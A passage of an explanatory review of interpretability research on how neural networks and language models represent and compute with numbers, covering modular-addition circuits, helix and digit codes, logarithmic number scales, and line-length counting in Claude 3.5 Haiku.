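Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested whether the clock method belongs to a wider family. Modular addition is one example of a group operation. Another is combining rearrangements of five objects, where doing one rearrangement and then another has the same result as a single rearrangement. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks represent each item as a matrix, multiply the matrices for the two inputs, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so this procedure is the clock method.

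Chughtai and colleagues trained two types of network on seven groups, with four random starts each, and concluded that all the networks used this general method. But most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, and the networks varied in which sets they learned and how many. They varied even when 50 networks with the same design were trained on the same rearrangement task. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles but not the details.

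Even weak universality is uncertain beyond modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Stander and colleagues, who found that networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions relied on sorting the rearrangements into subsets instead of multiplying matrices.

McCracken and colleagues propose a description that covers the clock, the pizza and other solutions, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, the principle behind the grid-cell example with periods of 3, 4 and 5. Modulo 66, a circle with frequency 11 has only six positions, each shared by the 11 numbers with the same remainder after division by 6, so a unit that responds to one position narrows the answer to 11 candidates. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same frequency gives 67 separate positions, but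 a unit can still respond to a cluster of neighbouring ones. The correct answer is where the clusters from several circles overlap.

This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clock networks, pizza networks and simpler feedforward networks. They found an exception in feedforward networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use every possible frequency. Adding another layer or learned embeddings reduces the number to a few, and they do not know why.

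An overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), then compared the clock and pizza methods more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the signals entering the feedforward layer, where pairs of inputs should form a circle in the clock method and fill a disc in the pizza method. The pairs filled a disc in both types of network, including a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each case.

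This is good evidence that the clock and pizza networks are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. Whether they use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed a description you want. The differences Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' outputs still need explaining, and McCracken's description is general enough to fit many methods that combine several circles. The details it leaves out could matter to someone trying to repair or control a particular network.

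Networks can also use circles that a standard analysis misses because it puts the numbers in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied multiplication modulo a prime, where earlier analyses had found a mixture of all frequencies. If each number is written as a power of the same base, multiplying the numbers only requires adding the exponents, which a clock can do. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the mixture reduced to a few clear frequencies.

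### From clock arithmetic to ordinary sums

A language model that adds 15 and 93 has to produce 108, not just its last digit, so it needs a magnitude code as well as residues.

Zhou and colleagues found both ingredients in GPT-2-XL after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260. They also found a period of about 2.5, which fits into ten exactly four times and so carries information about the last digit too. Their filtering experiment shows which layers rely on the slow waves, which represent magnitude, and which on the fast ones, which represent residues:

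| Layers filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feedforward | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The feedforward layers mainly supply the magnitude, and the attention layers mainly supply the residues. But the feedforward layers also seem to hold some of the residue information as a backup. Filtering the fast waves out of them does little harm on its own, but a lot when the attention layers have lost those waves too.

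The model approaches the answer gradually. Zhou and colleagues converted the activity after each of its 48 layers into a prediction. Between layers 20 and 30, these predictions were usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct answer. For 15 + 93, the feedforward part of layer 33 favoured even numbers, and layer 45 favoured numbers with the correct last digit.

Two other models, GPT-J and Phi-2, had similar periodic patterns without extra training when the prompt included four worked examples. Their errors were mostly multiples of 10 (93 per cent for GPT-J and 73 per cent for Phi-2), as expected if the residues were right and the magnitude was wrong. All the errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also multiples of 10. But the researchers could not examine the internal workings of those two models, and a model that added digit by digit and sometimes got the tens digit wrong would make the same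 errors.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of these right. Their generalized helix has nine components: one for the line, and a cosine and a sine for each of the four circles. Here is how a helix could represent 17 + 25:

| Part of the helix | 17 | 25 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
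| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| Period 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | ends in 2 or 7 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | ends in 2 |
| Period 100 | 61.2° | 90° | 151.2° | about 42 |
| Line | 17 | 25 | 42 | about 42 |

On the circle with period 100, consecutive numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so noise can easily shift the result by a few numbers. The circles with shorter periods correct this error. The line helps with larger sums, because 30 and 130 fall on the same point of a circle with period 100.

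Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to compare the helix with other descriptions of GPT-J's activity. They measured how much each inserted version raised the model's score for the answer that the inserted number should produce:

| Inserted activity | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| Real activity | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine strongest dimensions of the activity | 6.13 |
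| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered most of the effect of the real activity, and more than the nine dimensions that captured the most variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. Removing the helix hurt addition about as much as removing all of the activity at that point.

The helix works less well for some other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activity and 6.65 for the nine strongest dimensions. The model's number code probably has further structure that addition does not need. The code also seems to change with the number of digits, since the strongest pattern in GPT-J's number representations is close to a straight line from 0 to 99 but jumps at 100.

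Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, first copy the helices of the two numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn this into an answer. With only 1 per cent of the feedforward units active and the rest held at their average values, the model still solved 80 per cent of the problems it could normally solve.

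In this account the feedforward layers do the adding, but Zhou and colleagues found that residues depended mainly on attention. The two findings may be compatible. The models differ, and in GPT-J a few late attention heads pass on the finished sum, so attention layers can carry the answer's residues without computing them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock method, but they could not find the step that multiplies the coordinates. They showed that the models turn helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum, but this result would also fit other ways of combining angles, such as the pizza method. Their account fits least well for Llama3.1-8B, by far the most accurate of the three models. They suggest that its different type of feedforward layer may be the reason.

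### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva proposed in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) that language models have a separate circular code for each digit of a number. They trained circular probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each probe finds two directions in the model's activity, uses the activity along them as the coordinates of a point on a circle, and converts the point's angle into a digit, with 36 degrees per digit. In Mistral's best layer, the probes identified every number in the validation set correctly. They did much worse in the first few layers, before the model had processed the numeral in context.

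The code also seems to extend beyond written digits. Levy and Geva trained their probes on numerals and tested them on the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama. Accuracy peaked at 68.6 per cent, in layer 14, so the probes must have detected something more abstract than the numeral's shape or token. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that digits also form a circle in the deeper layers of Gemma, which receives each digit as a separate token.

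The digit account and the helix both represent the last digit on a circle with a period of 10, but they differ for the tens digit. If the tens digit has its own circle, as in the digit account, then 10 to 19 all share one position on it, and the code jumps by 36 degrees between 19 and 20. On the helix's circle with a period of 100, the code moves by 3.6 degrees per number.

A probe that reads the tens digit correctly can't distinguish between these two codes. On the smooth circle, 10 to 19 cover one 36-degree arc and 20 to 29 cover the next, so a probe that assigns one digit to each arc could succeed with either code. A better test would be whether activity changes more between 19 and 20 than between 18 and 19.

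The two codes also require different calculations. With separate digits, adding 17 and 25 means carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. The smooth circle needs no carrying, but it has to be more precise. *Close enough?* (2026) summarizes research that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that receive a three-digit number as a single token. It also describes an account in which a noisy carry signal causes errors in long sums by sometimes crossing the boundary between digits and making a digit wrong by one. A model could use a smooth code for short numbers and separate digits for long ones, particularly if its tokenizer splits the long ones.

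### Or a collection of narrow rules?

By contrast, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method. Each heuristic is a narrow rule by which particular feedforward units raise the scores of certain answers. For example, the researchers classified one unit as responding to results between 4 and 6 and to results with the pattern 005. Its strongest numerical outputs included "5", "05" and "005", but also unrelated numbers such as "948". Many units together raise the score of the correct answer, which no single unit determines alone.

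Kantamneni and Tegmark followed Nikankin and colleagues in their choice of models, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The teams may disagree partly because they studied different things. Nikankin and colleagues mainly classified what individual units do, while Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the code that those units take as input.

A unit that reads a circle can easily look as if it follows a narrow rule. For example, a unit's input might be a wave with period 10 that peaks at 5, and the unit might respond only when the wave is above 0.9. The wave is 1 for numbers ending in 5 and only 0.81 for numbers ending in 4 or 6, so the unit follows the rule "the result ends in 5". With a wave of period 100 that peaks at 50, the same threshold gives the rule "the result is between 43 and 57". The correct answer is the one that satisfies the most rules, much as the correct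 answer is where clusters overlap in McCracken and colleagues' account of small networks.

Some evidence supports this combined view. The inputs to GPT-J's most important feedforward units follow waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of the accuracy it had with the units' real inputs. Rules that do not depend on the helix could account for some of the remaining quarter.

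*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides stronger evidence from Llama. The researchers trained probes to find the circles that the model uses for addition, then applied them to tasks about cyclic concepts that the probes had not been trained on. The model still represented the numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10, even though the tasks had cycles of their own. Changing the position on these circles to match another number pushed the model's answer towards that number. Only a few units were involved in addition, and they fell into groups by period, which makes sense if many rules use the same circles.

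The two accounts can therefore agree about how numbers are represented, but it is still unclear how the models add those numbers. The feedforward units might carry out a general rotation that works for any pair of numbers, or they might use many local rules that each cover some pairs and together produce the same effect. To test this, researchers could shift the first number's position on the period-10 circle by 36 degrees before the model combines the two numbers. A general rotation would raise the last digit of the answer by 1 for nearly every pair, with 9 becoming 0. Local rules would probably do so for some pairs but fail for others, especially pairs that are rare in the training text.

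## Do language models compress large numbers as people do?

Several language models represent numerals on a compressed scale, where 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. A similar scale best fits the activity of monkeys' number neurons, although the monkeys saw dots rather than written digits. Researchers disagree about whether to call the models' scale logarithmic or linear, and about how much it reflects a number's size rather than how it is written. Nearly all the evidence about the models' internal activity comes from models with up to about 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

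### Two meanings of "linear"

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave three models addition problems containing numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number from the model's activity at its last digit, because the raw values covered too wide a range for ordinary regression. "Linear" in the title describes the probe, which multiplies the activity by a set of weights and adds up the results. The title is therefore compatible with a logarithmic code, in which the step from 1 to 2 is longer than the step from 101 to 102.

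The probes' estimates followed the true values closely at every layer, but fewer than half were within 1 per cent of the true value. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, numbers with the same digit count got similar estimates. By layer 10, the estimates also rose with value among numbers of the same length. The model may therefore start with a number's length and represent its value more precisely in later layers.

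AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing directly. They asked models to copy numbers from clusters around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and placed each cluster's activity on a single line. They calculated a spacing index, the ratio of each gap between neighbouring clusters to the gap before it. The index is 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps are equal, and 10 on a linear scale, where each gap is ten times as long as the last. An index below 1 means more compression than on a logarithmic scale.

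They chose the line using two methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activity varies most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) uses the values to find a direction along which activity varies with them.

| Model | Spacing index with PCA | Spacing index with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
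| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The PCA results are much closer to a logarithmic scale than to a linear one. PLS gives higher values because its direction is fitted to the raw numbers, which can make the scale look more linear than it is. PCA is more reliable for showing the main pattern, although in LLaMA-3.1-8B it barely kept the numbers in order (a rank correlation of 0.41).

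However, a model that represented only the number of digits would also have an index near 1, because each cluster has about one more digit than the last. AlQuabeh and colleagues tried to control for length by repeating the test with random strings of letters. The letter strings fitted a single line less well than the numbers. But in Pythia and Mistral, the order of the letter strings, which mostly reflects length, had a rank correlation of 0.89, not far below the 0.94 and 0.96 for numbers. Length could explain a good part of the result in those two models.

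### Numbers as strings of digits

A model can also treat 911 as a sequence of characters, as in a phone number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance:

- The numerical distance is 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|), which equals one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It is 0.5 for both 50 and 100 and for 500 and 1,000.
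- The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one numeral into the other. It is 1 for 100 and 200, because only the first digit changes.

In some prompts, the researchers marked the numbers as integers or as text with the programming terms "int" and "str". The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each measure explained, averaged across the models:

| Prompt | Numerical distance | Edit distance | Both |
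|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| Marked as integers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| Marked as text | 41% | 31% | 62% |

The ratings reflected both the size and the spelling of the numbers, and the prompt changed how much each mattered without eliminating either. The ratings also fit a compressed scale better than a linear one. When the researchers replaced the compressed distance with the simple difference between the numbers, that difference and the spelling measure together explained only 57 per cent of the variation for plain numbers.

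Marjieh and colleagues found a similar mixture inside Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe to read numerical distance, and its results correlated at 0.92 with that distance but also at 0.39 with edit distance. Some overlap is inevitable, since numbers close in value often share digits.

To test whether shared digits lead to mistakes, researchers told the models that a task required a concentration of, for example, 785 parts per million, and offered test tubes with 685 and 791. The closer value is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37 per cent of such problems with three-digit numbers and 47 per cent with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o almost never did (0.02 and 0.4 per cent).

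These mistakes do not match the similarity ratings very well. Edit distance explained 36 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B's, yet Llama chose the wrong tube far more often than GPT-4o did, on 11 per cent of the three-digit problems. Because "How similar are these numbers?" is a vague question, a model can answer it partly by comparing how the numbers are written and still judge size correctly when size clearly matters.

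Spelling may matter more in text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for tasks such as search. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that the similarity between these models' vectors for two numbers is more closely related to the characters the numbers share than to their numerical values.

### A logarithmic scale with jumps

Cacioli tried to resolve the dispute with representational similarity analysis (RSA), mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The 26 test numbers were 1 to 10, 15, the multiples of ten from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Each number appeared in five sentences, and Cacioli averaged each model's activity across them.

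At Llama's peak layers, the distances between its representations of numbers had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic prediction, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. The logarithmic prediction fit better at all 16 of the later layers that Cacioli analysed in each main model. It also fit better in Qwen-2.5-7B, though the correlations there were lower. The number of digits alone does not explain the pattern, because it accounted for 8 to 15 per cent of the variation, compared with 55 to 63 per cent for logarithmic distance.

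This is strong evidence for compression, but weaker evidence that the scale is exactly logarithmic. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, and Cacioli acknowledges that other smooth compressed scales could produce similar results.

Cacioli argues that linear probes can succeed even if the code is logarithmic, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. On a logarithmic scale, 105 is 51 per cent of the way from 100 to 110, so a probe based on equal spacing would be off by only about 0.1. The error is much larger between 1 and 1,000, where 32 is about halfway along the logarithmic scale and such a probe would decode it as about 500.

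The point about short ranges is correct, but it isn't needed to explain Zhu and colleagues' results. Their probes predicted logarithms throughout, though Cacioli describes them as favouring a linear target over a logarithmic one. The two sets of findings agree, and much of the dispute comes from the word "linear".

In a follow-up study, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) found that the scale is not entirely smooth. The study tested six models on the numbers from 4 to 20 and on 13 numbers between 70 and 130. At every layer in the main analysis, the scale fitted the distances between the models' hidden states better with an extra jump between 9 and 10 or between 99 and 100, where numerals gain a digit. Adding the jump around 100 raised Llama's best correlation from 0.44 to 0.68. There was no jump at 15, and at most a small one at 150.

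The jump between 9 and 10 appeared even in Llama, whose tokenizer gives each of these numbers a single token, so the jump doesn't require a change in the number of tokens. The models may have learned it from the different ways people use one-digit and two-digit numbers in text.

The follow-up also shows that the results depend heavily on the range of numbers. Between 70 and 130, the best correlations for the smooth logarithmic scale alone were only 0.14 to 0.44 across the six models. Magnitude dominates when the numbers run from 1 to 1,000, but among numbers of similar size, other influences such as digit count, shared digits, noise or a periodic code can have a greater relative effect.

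### How a periodic code could escape notice

A logarithmic code can coexist with a periodic one, as the line and circles of the helix do, because the two can use separate directions in the network's activity. Levy and Geva found circular digit codes in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, close relatives of Cacioli's main models.

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared two such directions in Qwen2.5-Math. The direction that separated odd from even numbers was at 88.8 degrees to the direction for magnitude, so a change along one hardly affects the other. But the numbers appeared in sentences such as "The set of odd numbers includes three", where the model processes the word "odd" before it reaches the number. The parity signal may have come partly from that word.

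Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns that the magnitude scales didn't explain, but only if those scales fitted poorly, with a value below 0.20 in most of the layers. The lowest value was 0.68, so Cacioli didn't run the check, but still reports no evidence of a leftover periodic code. A good overall fit can't support that conclusion, because a strong magnitude signal can hide a weaker periodic one in representational similarity analysis (RSA).

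The choice of test numbers makes the problem worse. Sixteen of the 26 numbers are multiples of 10, including every number above 15. Multiples of 10 leave no remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10, so circles with these periods add nothing to the distances between them. Apart from the multiples of 10, the only two numbers with the same last digit are 5 and 15. A period of 100 would be easier to detect, since multiples of 10 such as 20 and 70 have different positions on that circle.

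To see how much this matters, suppose a model places numbers on a logarithmic scale, with a distance of 1 for each tenfold increase, and also on a circle with period 10 whose opposite points are 0.5 apart:

| Pair | Distance on the logarithmic scale | Distance on the circle | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 50 and 500 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 47 and 57 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
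| 47 and 52 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The code looks purely logarithmic from the first two pairs alone. The last two pairs show that it also has a circular component, because 47 is much closer to 57 than to 52 in the code.

The follow-up study used consecutive numbers from 4 to 20, which would suit a search for periods of 2 and 5, but Cacioli compared the activity with only five patterns, none of them periodic. As in the test suggested for brains, researchers would also have to separate periodicity from spelling. They could compare the pair 12 and 17 with the pair 12 and 16. The numbers in each pair differ in one digit, but only 12 and 17 leave the same remainder when divided by 5.

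### Do the models make the same mistakes as people?

Besides the distance effect, people show a size effect. For a given difference, they compare two numerals faster when both are small. The ratio effect combines the two, as people answer faster when the ratio of the larger number to the smaller is higher. A language model does the same amount of computation to compare 8 and 9 as to compare 1 and 9, so researchers need a substitute for reaction time.

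Hu and colleagues measured how similar a model's representations of two numbers were, as Shah and colleagues had done in a 2023 study. They tested the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order and arithmetic. Distance and ratio predicted similarity almost perfectly in both BERT, an older language model, and Qwen2.5-Math. The size effect was consistent in BERT, but in Qwen2.5-Math it appeared only in "greater than" sentences and not in "smaller than" ones. These results are further evidence of a compressed scale, but they do not show that close numbers are harder for the models to compare.

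Direct comparisons of plain numerals are usually too easy to reveal such an effect. Cacioli therefore asked models to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight":

| Model | Correct answers | Weber fraction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.8% | 0.53 | not given |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

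Llama's and Qwen's accuracy depended on the ratio between the quantities, as Weber's law predicts, while Mistral's depended more on the difference. Cacioli notes that the Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen fall within a human range of 0.10 to 0.25. But the intervals around the models' estimates are very wide, and the human figure depends on the task. In the dot-matching experiment described earlier, adults had an average Weber fraction of 0.55, close to Mistral's result.

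Llama's pattern of errors also differs from what a Weber fraction of 0.2 would normally produce. An observer limited only by a noisy sense of magnitude would be right about 57 per cent of the time when one quantity was 5 per cent larger, and almost always when it was three times as large. Llama was right 75 per cent of the time in the first case and only 89 per cent in the second, so some of its mistakes probably had other causes, such as misinterpreting the expressions.

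Mistral's failure on one comparison test looks more like a problem with the prompt than a missing ability. The model got only 50 per cent of plain comparisons, such as 47 and 83, right because it favoured one answer position. Cacioli concluded that it could not use its magnitude code for comparisons. But in another part of the same study, both main models scored above 97 per cent on comparing plain numerals, and Mistral scored at least 99.9 per cent in the follow-up.

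Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found another gap between representation and behaviour. The models they tested compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation, but did worse when the notations differed, as in asking whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. On these mixed comparisons, seven open models answered correctly 50 to 70 per cent of the time, while linear probes recovered the right answer from the models' activity 94 to 99 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 answered 94 per cent correctly, and most of its errors were on numbers that were close together.

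The probes also suggest that the models use more than a rough magnitude scale. Yuchi and colleagues first estimated each number separately from a model's activity, then compared the two estimates. This method did no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15 per cent of each other. A probe trained to read the comparison directly did better, and much better in four of the seven models. Those models must have had more precise information than the separate estimates captured, perhaps from the digits.

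### A ratio effect without human text

A language model could show a ratio effect because it learned from text by people who have one. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) provide a useful test in *Learning to Learn a Language*. They trained a model on artificial sequences, with no real text, and then gave it 8,192 examples of three-digit comparisons in its prompt. Its accuracy was 97 per cent when one number was half the other and 68 per cent when the ratio was 14 to 15. When the model judged whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third, its accuracy fell from 93 to 62 per cent as the sum and the third number got closer.

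A model can therefore show a ratio effect without imitating human text. It doesn't need a magnitude code either, because a simple rule about digits can produce the effect. Suppose the model compares only the first digits and picks at random if they match. It will always be right when one number is half the other, as with 280 and 560, but it will be right only half the time for pairs like 420 and 450. If all three-digit pairs with a ratio of 14 to 15 are equally common, this rule gives the right answer for about 68 per cent of them. That is the same as the model's score, though the match could be a coincidence.

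### Comparing times and distances

Cacioli also tested 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 distances, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Both main models represented them on a compressed scale but compared them at chance level, getting 47 to 50 per cent right. Cacioli interprets this as a well-organised representation that the models can't use.

However, the durations and distances came in mixed units, so the models also had to convert between them. Cacioli found that the models represented different quantities in the same unit more similarly than equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes. The study plan called for a single-unit version if this happened, but Cacioli did not run it, so the results cannot show whether the models had trouble with magnitude or with units.

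Other models can compare quantities in different units fairly well. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on lengths and weights. Accuracy was high when the quantities were very different and dropped sharply when they were nearly equal. The same pattern would appear if the models converted both quantities to a common unit and compared them on a noisy logarithmic scale.

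Sasaki and colleagues found a better explanation, which is that the models seemed to combine two separate clues, one from the numbers and one from the units. These clues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because the first has the larger number but the second has the larger unit. In Qwen3-4B, the true logarithmic difference between two lengths explained only 2 per cent of the variation in the model's preferences when the lengths were within a factor of about 1.6. Which number and which unit was larger alone explained 76 per cent. Changing the parts of the activity that matched these two clues also shifted the answers more than changing a common magnitude did.

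### Which layers use the magnitude code?

To test whether the models use the logarithmic scale, Cacioli pushed their activity towards larger or smaller numbers. The first attempt, with plain numerals, failed because the models were so accurate that the push could hardly change their answers. With the mixed-format comparisons, a push at layer 5 of Llama changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the match with the logarithmic scale was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random push.

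This suggests that a clear pattern in a layer does not mean the model is using it there. But the effect in late layers may also be weak because of which tokens' activity was changed. When Zhu and colleagues replaced activity in Mistral during addition, replacing it at the tokens of the input numbers mattered mainly before layer 14. After layer 20, only changes at the end of the prompt had much effect, presumably because the information had already moved there. Later layers may also use magnitude in a way that pushing activity in a single direction does not affect.

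Zhu and colleagues could influence the result more strongly in the middle of the network. When they pushed the activity at layers 14 to 19 towards a larger answer, Mistral gave a larger answer 73 per cent of the time. But the push was imprecise. For example, it changed the answer to 2,936 + 3,519 from 6,455 to 12,515.

In their most informative test, Zhu and colleagues checked whether Mistral adds using a number's overall magnitude or its digits. Mistral processes numerals one digit at a time, and a probe at the last digit of 9,999 can read the approximate value of the whole number. They copied the activity from that digit to the last digit of 5,678 while the model was adding 1,234. The answer rose by one, from 6,912 to 6,913, as if 5,678 had become 5,679. It should have risen by thousands if the model took the number's overall magnitude from that position. The copied activity carried information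 about both the whole number and its last digit, but only the digit affected the sum.

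## How does a language model keep count while reading?

The language models in the last two sections received their numbers in writing. Models also track quantities that the text doesn't state, such as the number of characters since the start of a line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced this count through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, where they work. No symbol gives the count, so in that respect it is more like the number of dots in a picture than like a numeral.

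### Will the next word fit?

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To model such text, a language model has to predict a newline, the character that ends a line, whenever the next word would not fit. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. With a space, "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit, bringing the line to only 46.

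A person can see how much room is left on a line, but a language model receives a list of tokens that doesn't include their length in characters or the width of the page. To predict a line break, the model has to compute the number of characters already on the line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the word it is about to predict. Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, the model usually predicted newlines in the right places.

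### Ten features and one curve

A linear probe predicted the character count almost perfectly from Haiku's activity after layer 1 (R² = 0.985). But as with numerals, this does not show that the counts lie along a straight line in that activity.

The researchers used a dictionary, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ten features in the first layers had smooth, peaked tuning curves for the character count. One responded between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two or three features are active, and their relative strengths give a more precise position than any one of them could alone.

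The researchers also averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. In the first three dimensions, the curve looks like a helix. The ten features act roughly as markers along it.

Attention heads in the first two layers compute this character count. They multiply the number of tokens since the last newline by about four characters, the average length of a token, and then adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Ten tokens would give an estimate of 40 characters, which rises if several are long words. The result is approximate, and probes trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of about 5 characters.

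### Finding the end of the line

The newline tokens from earlier lines carry the line width, which the model represents on a curve similar to the one for character counts. The model compares the current count with the width using attention heads called boundary heads. An attention head transforms the activity at the current token and at earlier tokens, and attends most to the earlier tokens that match best. A boundary head rotates the count curve relative to the width curve, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If the offset were 5, a count of 45 would match a width of 50, and the head would respond most strongly five characters before the end of the line. The same rotation works for lines of any width.

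Gurnee and colleagues measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The best match between a count and a width was about 0.25 before the rotation and nearly 1 after it.

A single boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so Haiku combines about three heads with different offsets. Their summed output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

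Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. One straight boundary can therefore separate the words that fit from those that do not. When the researchers applied such a boundary to real text, it ranked a place that needed a newline above a place that did not 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about which word comes next.

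### Changing the count

Interventions show that Haiku uses this curve. When the researchers removed the dimensions that contain it from one early layer, the model became much worse at predicting newlines but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. They also replaced the average activity for 42 characters in the "aluminum" example with the average for other counts. Changing only the curve's six dimensions changed whether the model ended the line.

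The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to find a way to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous newline, also attend to the characters "@@". Programs that display changes to code use "@@" as a marker, where it might make sense to restart a line count. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line, drew the heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a newline, which originally had a probability of 0.79.

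The researchers tried 180 two-character sequences, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that did serious damage came mainly from code, and sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to do more damage. The researchers compare this to a visual illusion. The comparison is loose, but the test is good evidence for the mechanism because they chose "@@" after studying what the heads attend to.

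### Why the curve bends

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be told apart despite noise, but a transformer works badly if some of its activity is far larger than the rest. Suppose each count is a point that has to stay within a sphere of radius 1. The longest straight line through the sphere has a length of 2, which leaves 0.013 between neighbouring counts. The largest circle on the sphere has a length of 6.28 and leaves 0.042. In five dimensions, a curve that combines a constant with two circles, one with a period of 150 and one with a period of 75, has a length of 8.9 and leaves 0.059.

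Bending also lets the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their coordinates and adding up the results. If counts and widths were single numbers, their product would keep rising after the count passed the width. For a width of 50, it would be larger at a count of 60 than at 50. On a circle, the result is highest where the angles match, and a rotation can move that peak.

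The cost is a set of faint secondary responses, which the researchers call ringing. A probe for one count responds most strongly to that count and less to its neighbours, but further away its response rises slightly again. With 150 dimensions, each count could resemble only its close neighbours. A few dimensions leave room for only a few slow waves, and these cannot add up to one narrow peak without ripples on either side. The five-dimensional curve above, which for simplicity is a closed loop, shows the pattern:

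| Difference between two counts | Cosine similarity |
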